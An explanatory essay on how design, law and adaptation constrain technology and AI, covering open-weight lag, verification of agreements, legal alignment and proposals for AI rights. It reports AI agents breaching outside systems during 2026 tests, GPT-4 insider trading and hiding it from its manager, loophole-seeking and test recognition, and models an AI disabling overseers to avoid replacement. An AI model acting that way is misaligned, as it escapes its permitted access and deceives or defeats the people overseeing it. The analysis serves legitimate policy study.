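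Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argued that a design can settle a political dispute without a vote. His best-known example, though a questionable one, is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. According to Robert Caro's biography, the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses and the poor and Black passengers who rode them. Bernward Joerges replied in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that traffic rules already barred buses from the parkways. If so, the exclusion came from law, and the bridges only made it harder to reverse.

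A better example from Winner is Cyrus McCormick II, who spent about $500,000 in the 1880s on moulding machines for his Chicago reaper factory. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then he had used them to replace the skilled workers who ran the union. Winner's other example is the tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed without any such aim but which also had large effects. It cut the cost of harvesting by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s. A public university's research had changed who could earn a living from tomatoes, much as a farm bill might have.

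Winner also considers a bolder claim, that some technologies require, or at least suit, a particular kind of politics. An atom bomb requires a strict chain of command even in a democracy. Solar panels suit local control but don't require it, since one company could own them all. AI models seem closer to solar panels. A closed model, which runs only on computers its developer controls, suits central control because the developer can monitor its users and cut them off. An open-weight model suits dispersed control because anyone can run it privately. A company's choice of design therefore partly determines which laws will work, since a government can order a developer to withdraw a closed model but can't recall an open one that people have already downloaded.

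### Building the protection first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002) that societies should try to change the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this differential technological development. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes several kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, as a containment building does for a reactor. Defensive technologies limit the damage a risky technology can do, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. Substitutes, such as solar panels in place of coal, provide a similar benefit at lower risk.

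The order in which technologies arrive matters because harm can build up between the arrival of a dangerous technology and the arrival of a defense against it. If a tool for designing viruses arrives in 2030 and a factory that can make a new vaccine within a month arrives in 2033, the world is exposed for three years. Finishing the factory in 2030 would remove that gap without delaying the tool. Someone who thinks the dangerous technology is inevitable can therefore still support speeding up the defense, as long as the order can be changed.

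Barnett and colleagues think the order in which technologies arrive is roughly fixed. Drago replies that in computing, defence can come before attack, just as people can build bigger shields without first building bigger arrows. He points to the Apollo programme, in which the American government developed technologies that the market might not have produced for decades. Apollo is good evidence that governments can speed up a technology, but it provides little evidence about whether they can hold back a dangerous one, which is the harder half of Bostrom's proposal.

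Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). It means building quickly but favouring technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as clean indoor air, rapid vaccines and software that is hard to break into. He prefers tools that people can use without depending on a central authority, because an authority strong enough to protect everyone could also oppress them.

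In computing, however, attackers and defenders often want the same tool. A model that finds software flaws helps owners repair them and criminals exploit them, so it matters a lot who gets the model first. Private buyers also tend to spend too little on protection. When an office owner filters the air, visitors and their families benefit without paying, so the owner will buy less filtration than would be worthwhile for the city. Building codes or public money can make up the difference.

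Buterin came to rely on law as well. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he supported liability for harm from AI. If liability wasn't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

### What made cars safer

Road safety is a good case for separating what devices, laws and habits contribute. In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader accused American carmakers of neglecting safety, and Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act the following year. By 1968 federal rules required seat belts in new cars, but no state required people to wear them until New York did sixteen years later, in 1984, according to ABC17 News.

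| Year | People wearing belts | State laws on wearing them | Deaths prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 14% | New York passes the first | 63 |
| 1987 | 42% | 31 states | 189 |
| 1994 | 58% | 47 states | 261 |
| 2012 | 86% | All but New Hampshire, for adults | 387 |
| 2025 | 91.3% | All but New Hampshire, for adults | 411 |

The 1994 figure comes from Polson, Werth and Enriquez's *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey*, the 2012 figure from Safety+Health's *NHTSA*, and the latest from *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) by NHTSA, the American road safety agency. NHTSA's surveys in the 1980s covered only 19 cities, so the early and late figures aren't perfectly comparable. The last column is a simple calculation for people in the front seats of cars. It multiplies belt use by 45%, NHTSA's estimate, reported by the National Safety Council, of how much a belt reduces the risk of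 death.

Seat belt use stayed low while the law required only that cars have belts, then tripled in three years when new laws required people to wear them. Publicity campaigns and police checks accompanied these laws and explain part of the increase, but such a sudden change is hard to explain without the laws. Much of today's belt use is habit. Roughly three quarters of people in New Hampshire wear belts, although the law there doesn't require adults to.

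The calculation probably overstates what the laws achieved. In 2024, 91.2% of people wore belts, but those who didn't made up 48.4% of the dead. If the two groups had otherwise been alike, people without belts would have made up only about 15%. Part of the gap exists because belt use is surveyed in daylight, while many fatal crashes happen at night. But people who ignore belt laws evidently also have more dangerous crashes, so a law that mostly persuades careful drivers saves fewer lives than one might expect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) that belts did reduce deaths, but by significantly less than NHTSA assumed.

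NHTSA estimates that safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Seat belts, which work only if people wear them, account for more than 330,000 of these, over half the total. NHTSA's later *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. Collision Repair Mag reports that the agency puts the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at roughly $1 trillion.

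These estimates are uncertain, and the agency is assessing its own rules. Jensen quotes its admission that no database could support an exact count of lives saved. It is also unclear how many of the devices manufacturers would have fitted without the law. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, well before Congress acted. But even if the standards produced only a tenth of the benefit, they were worth their cost.

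Better vehicles were only part of the reason driving became safer. Safety+Health reports that the death rate for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. NHTSA estimates that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 carried a 56% lower risk of death than one in the late 1950s. By these figures, vehicle technology, including belts, cut the risk of death to 44% of its original level, and everything else, probably including safer roads and less drink-driving, cut it further to 19%.

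### Avoid, defend, remedy

Several kinds of protection can also work together against harm from AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) separates measures that change which AI systems exist or who can get them from measures that reduce the harm a given system does once people have it. It calls the second kind adaptation and divides it into three stages. Society can make harmful use less likely (avoidance), stop the use from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage when it succeeds (remedy).

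Phishing illustrates the stages. A criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into giving up access. A company can make these attacks harder to attempt by making its staff directory harder to obtain. It can train employees and let very few of them see sensitive files, so that fewer attempts succeed. It can also plant misleading documents among the real ones, so that a successful thief gains less.

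The table applies the same division to attacks on infrastructure such as power grids. Most of the examples come from Bernardi and colleagues.

| Stage | Technical measures | What law can add |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Detecting and tracing intruders | Prosecution, including across borders |
| Defend | AI that finds and repairs flaws | Duties to repair flaws and share warnings |
| Remedy | Backup power, duplicate systems | Compensation, compulsory repair drills |

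Modest measures at each stage of an attack can together reduce losses substantially. If criminals make 100 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $5 million, the expected loss is $50 million. Cutting the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage by 30% each reduces the loss to about $17 million. A single measure would have to be about 66% effective to achieve the same reduction. In practice the gain may be smaller, because attackers who meet a good defence may try harder or choose a weaker target.

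A prison sentence comes after a crime, but Bernardi and colleagues point out that its deterrent effect belongs to the avoidance stage. Deterrence works only if someone is deciding whether to do the harmful thing and expects to get caught.

They stress adaptation because control over development gets harder as training costs fall. Adaptation in this sense is close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The computing needed to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million at least, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By a later count, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. But adaptation can be slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known.

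The scheme is less convincing for loss of control over AI. One of its defences is to make AI systems act as people wish even when nobody can supervise them effectively. That would be a very good defence, but building it means solving the alignment problem, and changing the rest of society doesn't do that.

### How long defenders have

Dangerous abilities usually appear first in a few closed models and spread later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do. She thinks governments should use this time to prepare rather than try to stop the spread indefinitely.

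Toner's argument depends on the difference between supervising the most advanced models and containing a fixed level of ability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a government supervising the frontier has only a few large projects to watch. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. If that level is enough to help a novice attack a power grid, a government trying to contain it will have to watch more and more people, and eventually anyone with a good gaming computer. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

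The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how much time safeguards provide, since they are easy to remove from a model that anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an estimate at the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range. The two estimates come from different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

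The practical effect depends on how long repairs take. Suppose a closed model with a new ability to find software flaws appears on 1 January. Suppliers of hospital software use it to find and repair their flaws by 1 April, and hospitals take another five months, until 1 September, to install the repairs. If an open model reaches the same ability on 1 May, criminals have four months to use it against hospitals that haven't yet installed the repairs.

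| Lag of open models | Unprotected if repairs take 8 months | Unprotected if repairs take 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 7 months | 1 month | None |

Delaying the spread of models by three more months would help these hospitals as much as installing the repairs three months sooner. Giving suppliers the model two months before its release would also help. Toner supports short delays for this reason, and also supports better forecasts of which abilities are coming.

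Early access seems to help large companies. A post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a study of 13 big American firms that received Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. They disclosed about 120% more security flaws than expected when compared with Chinese technology firms, but only about 40% more when compared with other large non-Chinese firms. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and disclosing a flaw doesn't repair it on every customer's computer. A small hospital without a security team would probably gain much less from the same access.

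The buffer also shrinks if defenders learn about a danger late. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). On 1 December, AISI revealed that the model had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). If open models match it six to seven months after its release, in March or April 2027, defenders who first heard of the danger in December will have had only three or four months to prepare.

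That calculation is only a rough guide. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, the network had no security staff, and a configuration error gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also warned in its earlier study that past lags don't predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps in ability.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that open models lag almost twice as far behind closed ones as public tests suggest. But an open model can be dangerous without matching the best closed one. In a test that Mediafax describes, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek completed 73% of the tasks in simulated break-ins, compared with 81% for an OpenAI model with restricted access. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model.

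A repair can even create a new danger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, used security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to work out attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser. Each attack cost about $1,000. For flaws like these, delivering repairs quickly may help more than restricting the best models.

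Toner doubts that her approach would be enough if several dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. She also doesn't apply her argument to AI that escapes human control, because people have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

### AI agents that broke into outside systems

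In 2026, AI agents from two leading developers entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, with no criminal involved. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

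Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

Breaking into computers was already illegal. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access computers without permission, but nobody at either company seems to have intended these break-ins. The threat of prison can influence a person who is deciding whether to attack. It does much less about an engineer who misconfigures a test, and there is little reason to expect it to deter the agent. (Legal alignment is an attempt to make agents follow the law by design.)

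Law may have helped beforehand in ways that are hard to observe. Companies isolate their tests partly to avoid being sued over a breach. Still, the isolation was a technical safeguard, and when it failed, no legal requirement provided a second barrier.

After the attack on Hugging Face, California had legal grounds to sue OpenAI, but the law did little to establish quickly what had happened, because SB 53 didn't require a report. The public learned the details mainly because OpenAI published its own account and let two research groups, METR and Redwood, investigate. A company that wanted to hide more could have refused to do either. Even a reporting duty wouldn't have helped during the first week, because OpenAI apparently didn't know that the agents were its own. To identify their own agents, developers would need records that let them trace what each agent does.

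A law could require developers to isolate agents during tests and keep such records, much as the 1968 rules required carmakers to install seat belts. Inspectors could then check that staff use the protection, as police check that drivers wear belts. OpenAI's ban on internet access during training is voluntary. A legal duty would also bind its rivals, so a company that paid for safety would be at less of a disadvantage. The law would probably last longer if it specified the result, that no agent reaches an outside system without permission, and let developers choose the equipment.

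### Agreements that inspectors could check

A government can't simply send inspectors into another country's companies as it can into its own, so an international agreement on AI depends on what governments can verify about one another. Nuclear inspectors can look for enriched uranium, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes as a physical bottleneck that made nonproliferation at least somewhat enforceable.

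The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, so an agreement between those two countries would cover roughly four fifths of it. The largest data centres also need substations and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images, but the images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

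To check what a developer declares about its training runs, inspectors would need information from the chips themselves. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the declaration.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret training run used 5% of the registered chips, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling would miss unregistered chips, and rival governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the records. Toner thinks features built into chips are potentially promising for checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China, but need much more technical work.

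| Agreement | What inspectors would need | Possible with present means? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on very large data centres | Satellite images, electricity records, site visits | Largely |
| Register of advanced chips | Sales records and spot checks | Partly, because of smuggling and older chips |
| Cap on computing power for one training run | Records from inside data centres | Only with the host's cooperation |
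| Duty to report escaped agents | Developers' records, reports from victims | Partly, because some victims won't notice |
| Ban on publishing the most capable models | Monitoring of public downloads | Breaches are easy to detect but hard to undo |
| Ban on harmful uses of downloaded models | Access to private computers | No |

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that inspections modelled on nuclear arms control are no longer enough for weapons of mass destruction, because nobody can verify how people use a capable model that they run on their own hardware. An agreement to limit the largest training runs is more realistic, but each time governments lowered the limit to keep up with better training methods, they would have to inspect more data centres.

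## Whether law can bind AI agents themselves

An AI system that itself refused to break the law would help when inspectors can't see what people do with a model on a private computer. It would also help when agents do something their developer didn't intend, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some writers therefore want engineers to build AI agents that obey the law. Others want the law to treat agents as legal persons, which can own property, sign contracts and sue, as companies do.

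### Shared laws or shared values

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people living among far more capable robots should care more about sharing laws with them than about sharing values. He compared this to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for people they like, low prices and safety from thieves. They don't need the locals to share their views on religion or art, as long as the locals respect their property. Hanson thought people with savings could likewise live comfortably among robots that respected their property.

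Hanson developed the argument in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that powerful AI with the wrong values would be a disaster. Hanson thinks people fear robots for the same reasons they fear foreigners: they may distrust strangers, expect richer newcomers to outbid them for houses by the sea, or worry about war and theft. He argues that only distrust of strangers has much to do with values, and that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who disagree about a great deal. Different values can even help, since robots that preferred mountains would leave seaside houses cheaper.

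One reply is that shared values would be far better than shared law, if they were achievable. A retired woman in a law-abiding country gets what she can pay for, but if everyone there wanted above all to make her happy, she would need neither savings nor police. Shared values would also guard against harms that no legislator had thought to forbid.

The advantage of law is that outsiders can check whether it is obeyed. An inspector can find out whether a factory dumped waste in a river, but not whether its managers care about the river. Similarly, a programmer may have good grounds for believing that her AI system shares human values, but everyone else has to take her word for it. They can more easily test whether the system enters computers without permission. However, a test helps only if somebody can act on the result. If one AI system quickly became more powerful than the rest of the world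 combined, nobody could punish it for breaking rules, so people would depend on its values.

### Designing agents to obey

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three research directions in legal alignment: making AI systems follow the content of legal rules, using legal methods to interpret unclear instructions, and copying institutions that the law developed to manage trust between people.

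| Direction | Example | What the developer does | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow legal rules | An agent building a website copies only material it has permission to use | Gives the agent tools for checking licences | How often it copies protected material |
| Interpret as lawyers do | An agent told to "respect privacy" must decide whether to unmask an anonymous account | Trains it on examples of legal reasoning | Whether it considers similar cases and the purpose of the instruction |
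| Copy legal institutions | An assistant handles its user's money | Blocks transactions the user hasn't authorised | How often it exceeds its authority or fails to ask |

The main attraction of using legal rules is that they can come from democratic institutions. Companies now write most of the documents that specify how an AI system should behave, and the public has little say in them. In a democracy, legislators make laws in public, courts test them in real disputes, and voters can replace the legislators. When a parliament amends a law, the standard for AI changes too, although engineers still have to update the system.

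The example of the financial assistant in the last row draws on agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent must stay within the authority she is given and sometimes must ask for clarification before acting. Researchers have also suggested that AI assistants should owe their users a duty of loyalty, like the one trustees owe to the people whose money they manage.

Developers would have to make some choices that legislators usually make. Suppose an agent runs on servers in Ireland, works for a client in Brazil and sends advertisements to people in India. Its developer has to decide which country's advertising rules the agent should follow, or give it a way to work that out. Kolt and colleagues suggest databases of each country's law that an agent could consult before it acts, and tests of whether it picks the right country's law.

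In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should rigorously obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law and refuse illegal orders from the people they serve. An official who wants to jail opponents unlawfully currently needs police officers and clerks, some of whom may refuse. Replacing them with AI agents that obeyed every order would remove this check.

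O'Keefe and colleagues also want the law to impose duties on AI agents directly. An agent can't commit a crime today because the law doesn't recognise it as capable of having duties. Kolt and colleagues point out that, even without a change in the law, developers can design an agent to act as the law would require of a person in its place. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use this idea when they refer to the risk of a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

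### Testing for obedience

Most existing tests, such as bar exams, measure what AI systems know about law, which is a poor guide to whether they obey it. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2024), Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 manage investments for a simulated firm. It received an inside tip about a company, traded on it despite knowing that management disapproved of insider trading, and hid its reason from its manager.

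Kolt and colleagues therefore want tests in which agents carry out realistic tasks, with human workers doing the same tasks for comparison. They also recommend trying to provoke violations and studying agents already in use. The few existing tests of compliance mostly cover narrow areas, such as European privacy law.

Such tests would have to be large. If an agent breaks the law once in every 1,000 tasks, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 test tasks without a violation. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 tasks. With the same violation rate, a company's agents would break the law about 1,000 times a day if they did a million tasks daily. The calculation assumes that agents behave the same way in tests as in use, but some systems can recognise when they are being tested.

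An agent can also obey the words of a law while defeating its purpose. The security researcher Bruce Schneier imagines giving an AI system all the world's financial data and regulations and the goal of making as much money as it legally can. He expects it to find loopholes, some of them too complicated for people to notice. A test that counts violations would not detect this behavior, because using a loophole breaks no law.

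However, perfect obedience isn't always desirable. Legislators often write rules on the assumption that people will sometimes break them, as drivers do when they speed to hospital in an emergency. Some laws are also evil. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would clearly refuse to follow laws supporting genocide or slavery. But they warn that systems that choose which laws to obey could erode the rule of law. They suggest international human rights as one possible guide. This seems sensible, but it means an agent needs some values besides respect for the law.

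### Agents that use and write the law

Obedience is only one part of an agent's relationship to law. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents as subjects, consumers and producers of law. It illustrates the first two roles with a start-up whose founder uses agents instead of employees. One agent collects market data from websites, another searches patents for product ideas, and a third prepares financial forecasts for investors. These agents may breach the websites' terms of use, infringe a patent or mislead the investors, so in practice they are subjects of law, whatever their legal status.

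The same agents become consumers of law when they need to buy data, license a patent or agree terms with an investor. If the seller doesn't deliver the data, the start-up may want its agent to sue. The agent can't do this itself because it isn't a legal person, but it could pay someone to help. Kolt notes that several websites already let AI agents hire people.

AI systems have also begun to produce law. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law that ChatGPT had written about water meters, and some American federal judges have used AI for research and drafting. Kolt points out that an agent with influence over the rules could weaken the ones that apply to it, for example by drafting looser cryptocurrency regulations that make its own payments easier. Anthropic has already let its models help write the document that guides Claude's behaviour. The document lists several Claude models as authors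 alongside five employees, and says the models often supplied the first draft. This is less alarming as long as the employees can reject what the models write.

### A game between people and AI

Legal alignment tries to change what agents are disposed to do. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what the law could do if that fails and people have to live with capable AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. They use game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. An AI system's payoff measures how far it achieves its goals, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious.

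They consider AI of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side. GPT-4 was too weak to resist its owner. A system that could reliably overpower humanity might neither fear people nor need anything from them. Between these extremes, humans and AI both have something to lose from a fight.

People and AI systems can each attack the other side or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes switching an AI system off, retraining it or taking complete control of it.

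| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both kept the peace. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory.

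Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes the two sides into this game. An AI system is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner has a strong reason to replace it, and the police and courts would support the owner if the system resisted. A system that can plan ahead would expect this. Its best chance of pursuing its goals might be to disable anyone able to stop it, including the government.

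The result depends on the assumed payoffs. If a successful surprise attack were worth only 2,500, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could fit the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, so their model shows how conflict could arise but not how likely it is.

### Why they propose rights to trade

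Threatening to punish an AI for bad behaviour by switching it off will not deter it if it expects its owner to switch it off anyway.

Basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, would give it something to lose. In one version of the game, people can still make the AI work for them but have to treat it better than before, so it gets 1,500 by obeying and people get 3,500. Obeying is then better for the AI than fighting for 1,000, and people prefer this to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. (Oddly, people who became kinder and left it alone would be less safe, because it could then gain 5,000 by attacking.)

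This peace is fragile. If a successful surprise attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides have only 3,999 to divide when people exploit an obedient AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so no division satisfies both. People also give something up every day under the protections, so an AI system would have reason to doubt that the protections would last.

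Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, which companies already have. A contract makes both sides better off. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use for its own goals. If the system had no property rights, its owner could take the computing power back. If it had no right to sue for harm, the buyer could threaten to destroy the system unless it worked for less.

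In their model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. If one side breaks the contract, a court makes it pay, so cheating brings less than honest trade. A surprise attack brings 5,000 but can happen only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, so trade has become the better choice.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to self-improvement, privacy or unlimited copying, which they think would make people less safe. They leave open whether AI systems should have political rights, noting that foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts without being able to vote. But limits on copying and self-improvement would be hard to combine with letting an AI system freely use the computing power it earns, because copying or improving itself may be the best way to advance its goals. To enforce those limits, somebody would have to monitor how the system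 used its own property.

### How secure the peace would be

Trade makes a better outcome possible for both sides, but they could still end up attacking each other. If an AI system expects people to attack, it still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade. Each side therefore needs some confidence that the other will trade, and how much it needs depends on how valuable the trade will be. The table assumes that each side must decide at the start whether to attack or trade.

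| Number of trades expected | Total gain to each side | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

With 2,000 trades, for example, an AI system that thinks people are equally likely to trade or attack expects the same payoff, 3,000, whether it trades or attacks. Rights would therefore help much more if both sides expected a long and profitable relationship.

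The model also gives a gain in the distant future the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades were necessary, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. That limit is equivalent to a discount of about 20% a year if there is one trade a day, but only 0.7% a year if there is one a month. An AI system that expected its developer to replace it within a year would therefore have little reason to wait for the gains from trade, unless its rights protected it from replacement.

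A known end date also undermines cooperation. In the final round, attacking yields 5,000, compared with 3 from trading, so each side would want to attack before the other did. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation requires an open-ended relationship.

They support the model with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and Israelis given stocks to trade in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns people, who share many values and can't copy themselves. Trade also didn't prevent Britain and Germany, which were important trading partners, from going to war in 1914.

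Another of their examples shows a weakness in treating humanity as a single player. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent because it could confiscate their wealth. Portugal lost much of its commercial class, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business there. The country would have been richer if it had left the merchants alone, but the Inquisition kept what it seized, and the king could do little to stop it. An AI company or a security agency might likewise gain from breaking a peace that benefits everyone else.

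### Enforcing law against the stronger side

Courts can't enforce a promise not to overthrow them, even though they can order someone to pay for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein accept this, so they rely on many small contracts instead of one large treaty. They also argue that law could matter without an enforcer, because it helps each side predict what the other will do. Drivers keep to one side of the road mostly because they expect others to, and would do so without police.

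Kolt sees three obstacles to controlling advanced agents through punishment. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them business, people may be unable to shut down agents more capable than themselves, and nobody knows whether the threat would deter an agent. He considers an alternative based on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's observation that many people treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, whether or not anyone is watching. An agent that did this wouldn't need a stronger enforcer, but Kolt calls it an open question whether anyone can build such an agent.

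Hanson instead recommends that people and robots live under the same institutions and mix as much as possible, so that they form alliances with each other. Suppose thousands of AI systems own property and rely on contracts with one another. A court that let one of them rob people would make the others' property less secure, so they would have their own reason to stop the robbery.

History only partly supports this argument. In the nineteenth-century United States, courts reliably enforced contracts between settlers, and settlers' property was safe, while governments took Native American land. The Cherokee adopted a written constitution in 1827, and in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. The federal government expelled them anyway in 1838, and thousands died. Hanson could reply that American law treated the Cherokee as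 a separate people, which is what he advises against. But AI systems could easily tell people from machines, and if they were the stronger side, they would decide whether the law treated the two differently.

His answer also depends on there being many independent AI systems. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first AI with human-level abilities will be the only one that matters, because its copies would act together and investors would lose interest in funding rivals. No other AI system would then have a stake in stopping it. In 2026 several companies have models of similar ability, which makes a single dominant AI seem less likely, though these models could still cooperate against people.

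### When human labour is worth little

The peace Salib and Goldstein describe lasts only as long as people have something to sell to AI. They argue that this could be a long time, because people may remain better at some tasks, such as delicate manual work, and even if AI becomes better at everything, it may still gain by hiring people.

They explain the second reason with the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she hires the accountant. Economists call this comparative advantage.

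An AI system can copy itself, so unlike the lawyer, it won't run short of time. It may run short of chips or electricity instead, and the outcome for people depends on which. If repairing a server would take computing time that the AI values at 50, and the food and energy for a human mechanic are worth 20 to it, it hires the mechanic. If energy is scarce and the mechanic's needs are worth 80, it does the repair itself. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that in the second case the AI would have a strong incentive to take over the world's energy supply and leave people without any.

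Even in the favourable case, comparative advantage shows only that trade is better than no trade, not that the wage is enough to live on or that trade is better than theft. Hanson mentions horses, most of which could not earn enough to cover the cost of keeping them once cars arrived. His solution is for people to save now and live off their property later instead of wages.

This could work very well if AI made the economy grow quickly, because even a small share of a huge economy can support a comfortable life. But Salib and Goldstein's model works only if people have something AI systems want, and retired people have only their property. An AI system could take all the useful property at once instead of trading for it, and once retired people have sold it, the system gains nothing by continuing to trade with them. Retired people are safe from their neighbours partly because the police are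 stronger than any neighbour, but the police may not be stronger than AI systems.

Trade could also shift the balance of power, even if AI systems honor every contract. If they own 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%, they will own half of the world's wealth in about 30 years.

### Which copy signed the contract

A legal person needs a lasting identity so that others know whom to pay or sue. A human being has one body, but a model can run as thousands of copies at once, and its developer can alter it overnight. Suppose one copy borrows $1 million, sends the money to a second copy and deletes itself. If each copy is a separate person, the lender has nobody to sue. If all the copies are one person, a mistake by any of them could bankrupt the rest, including copies working for clients who had nothing to do with the loan.

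Salib and Goldstein don't settle how to count AI systems. For their model, they think copies that have identical goals and can coordinate are best treated as one decision-maker. This is reasonable for predicting a conflict but less useful to a court, which would need to know whether the copies do coordinate.

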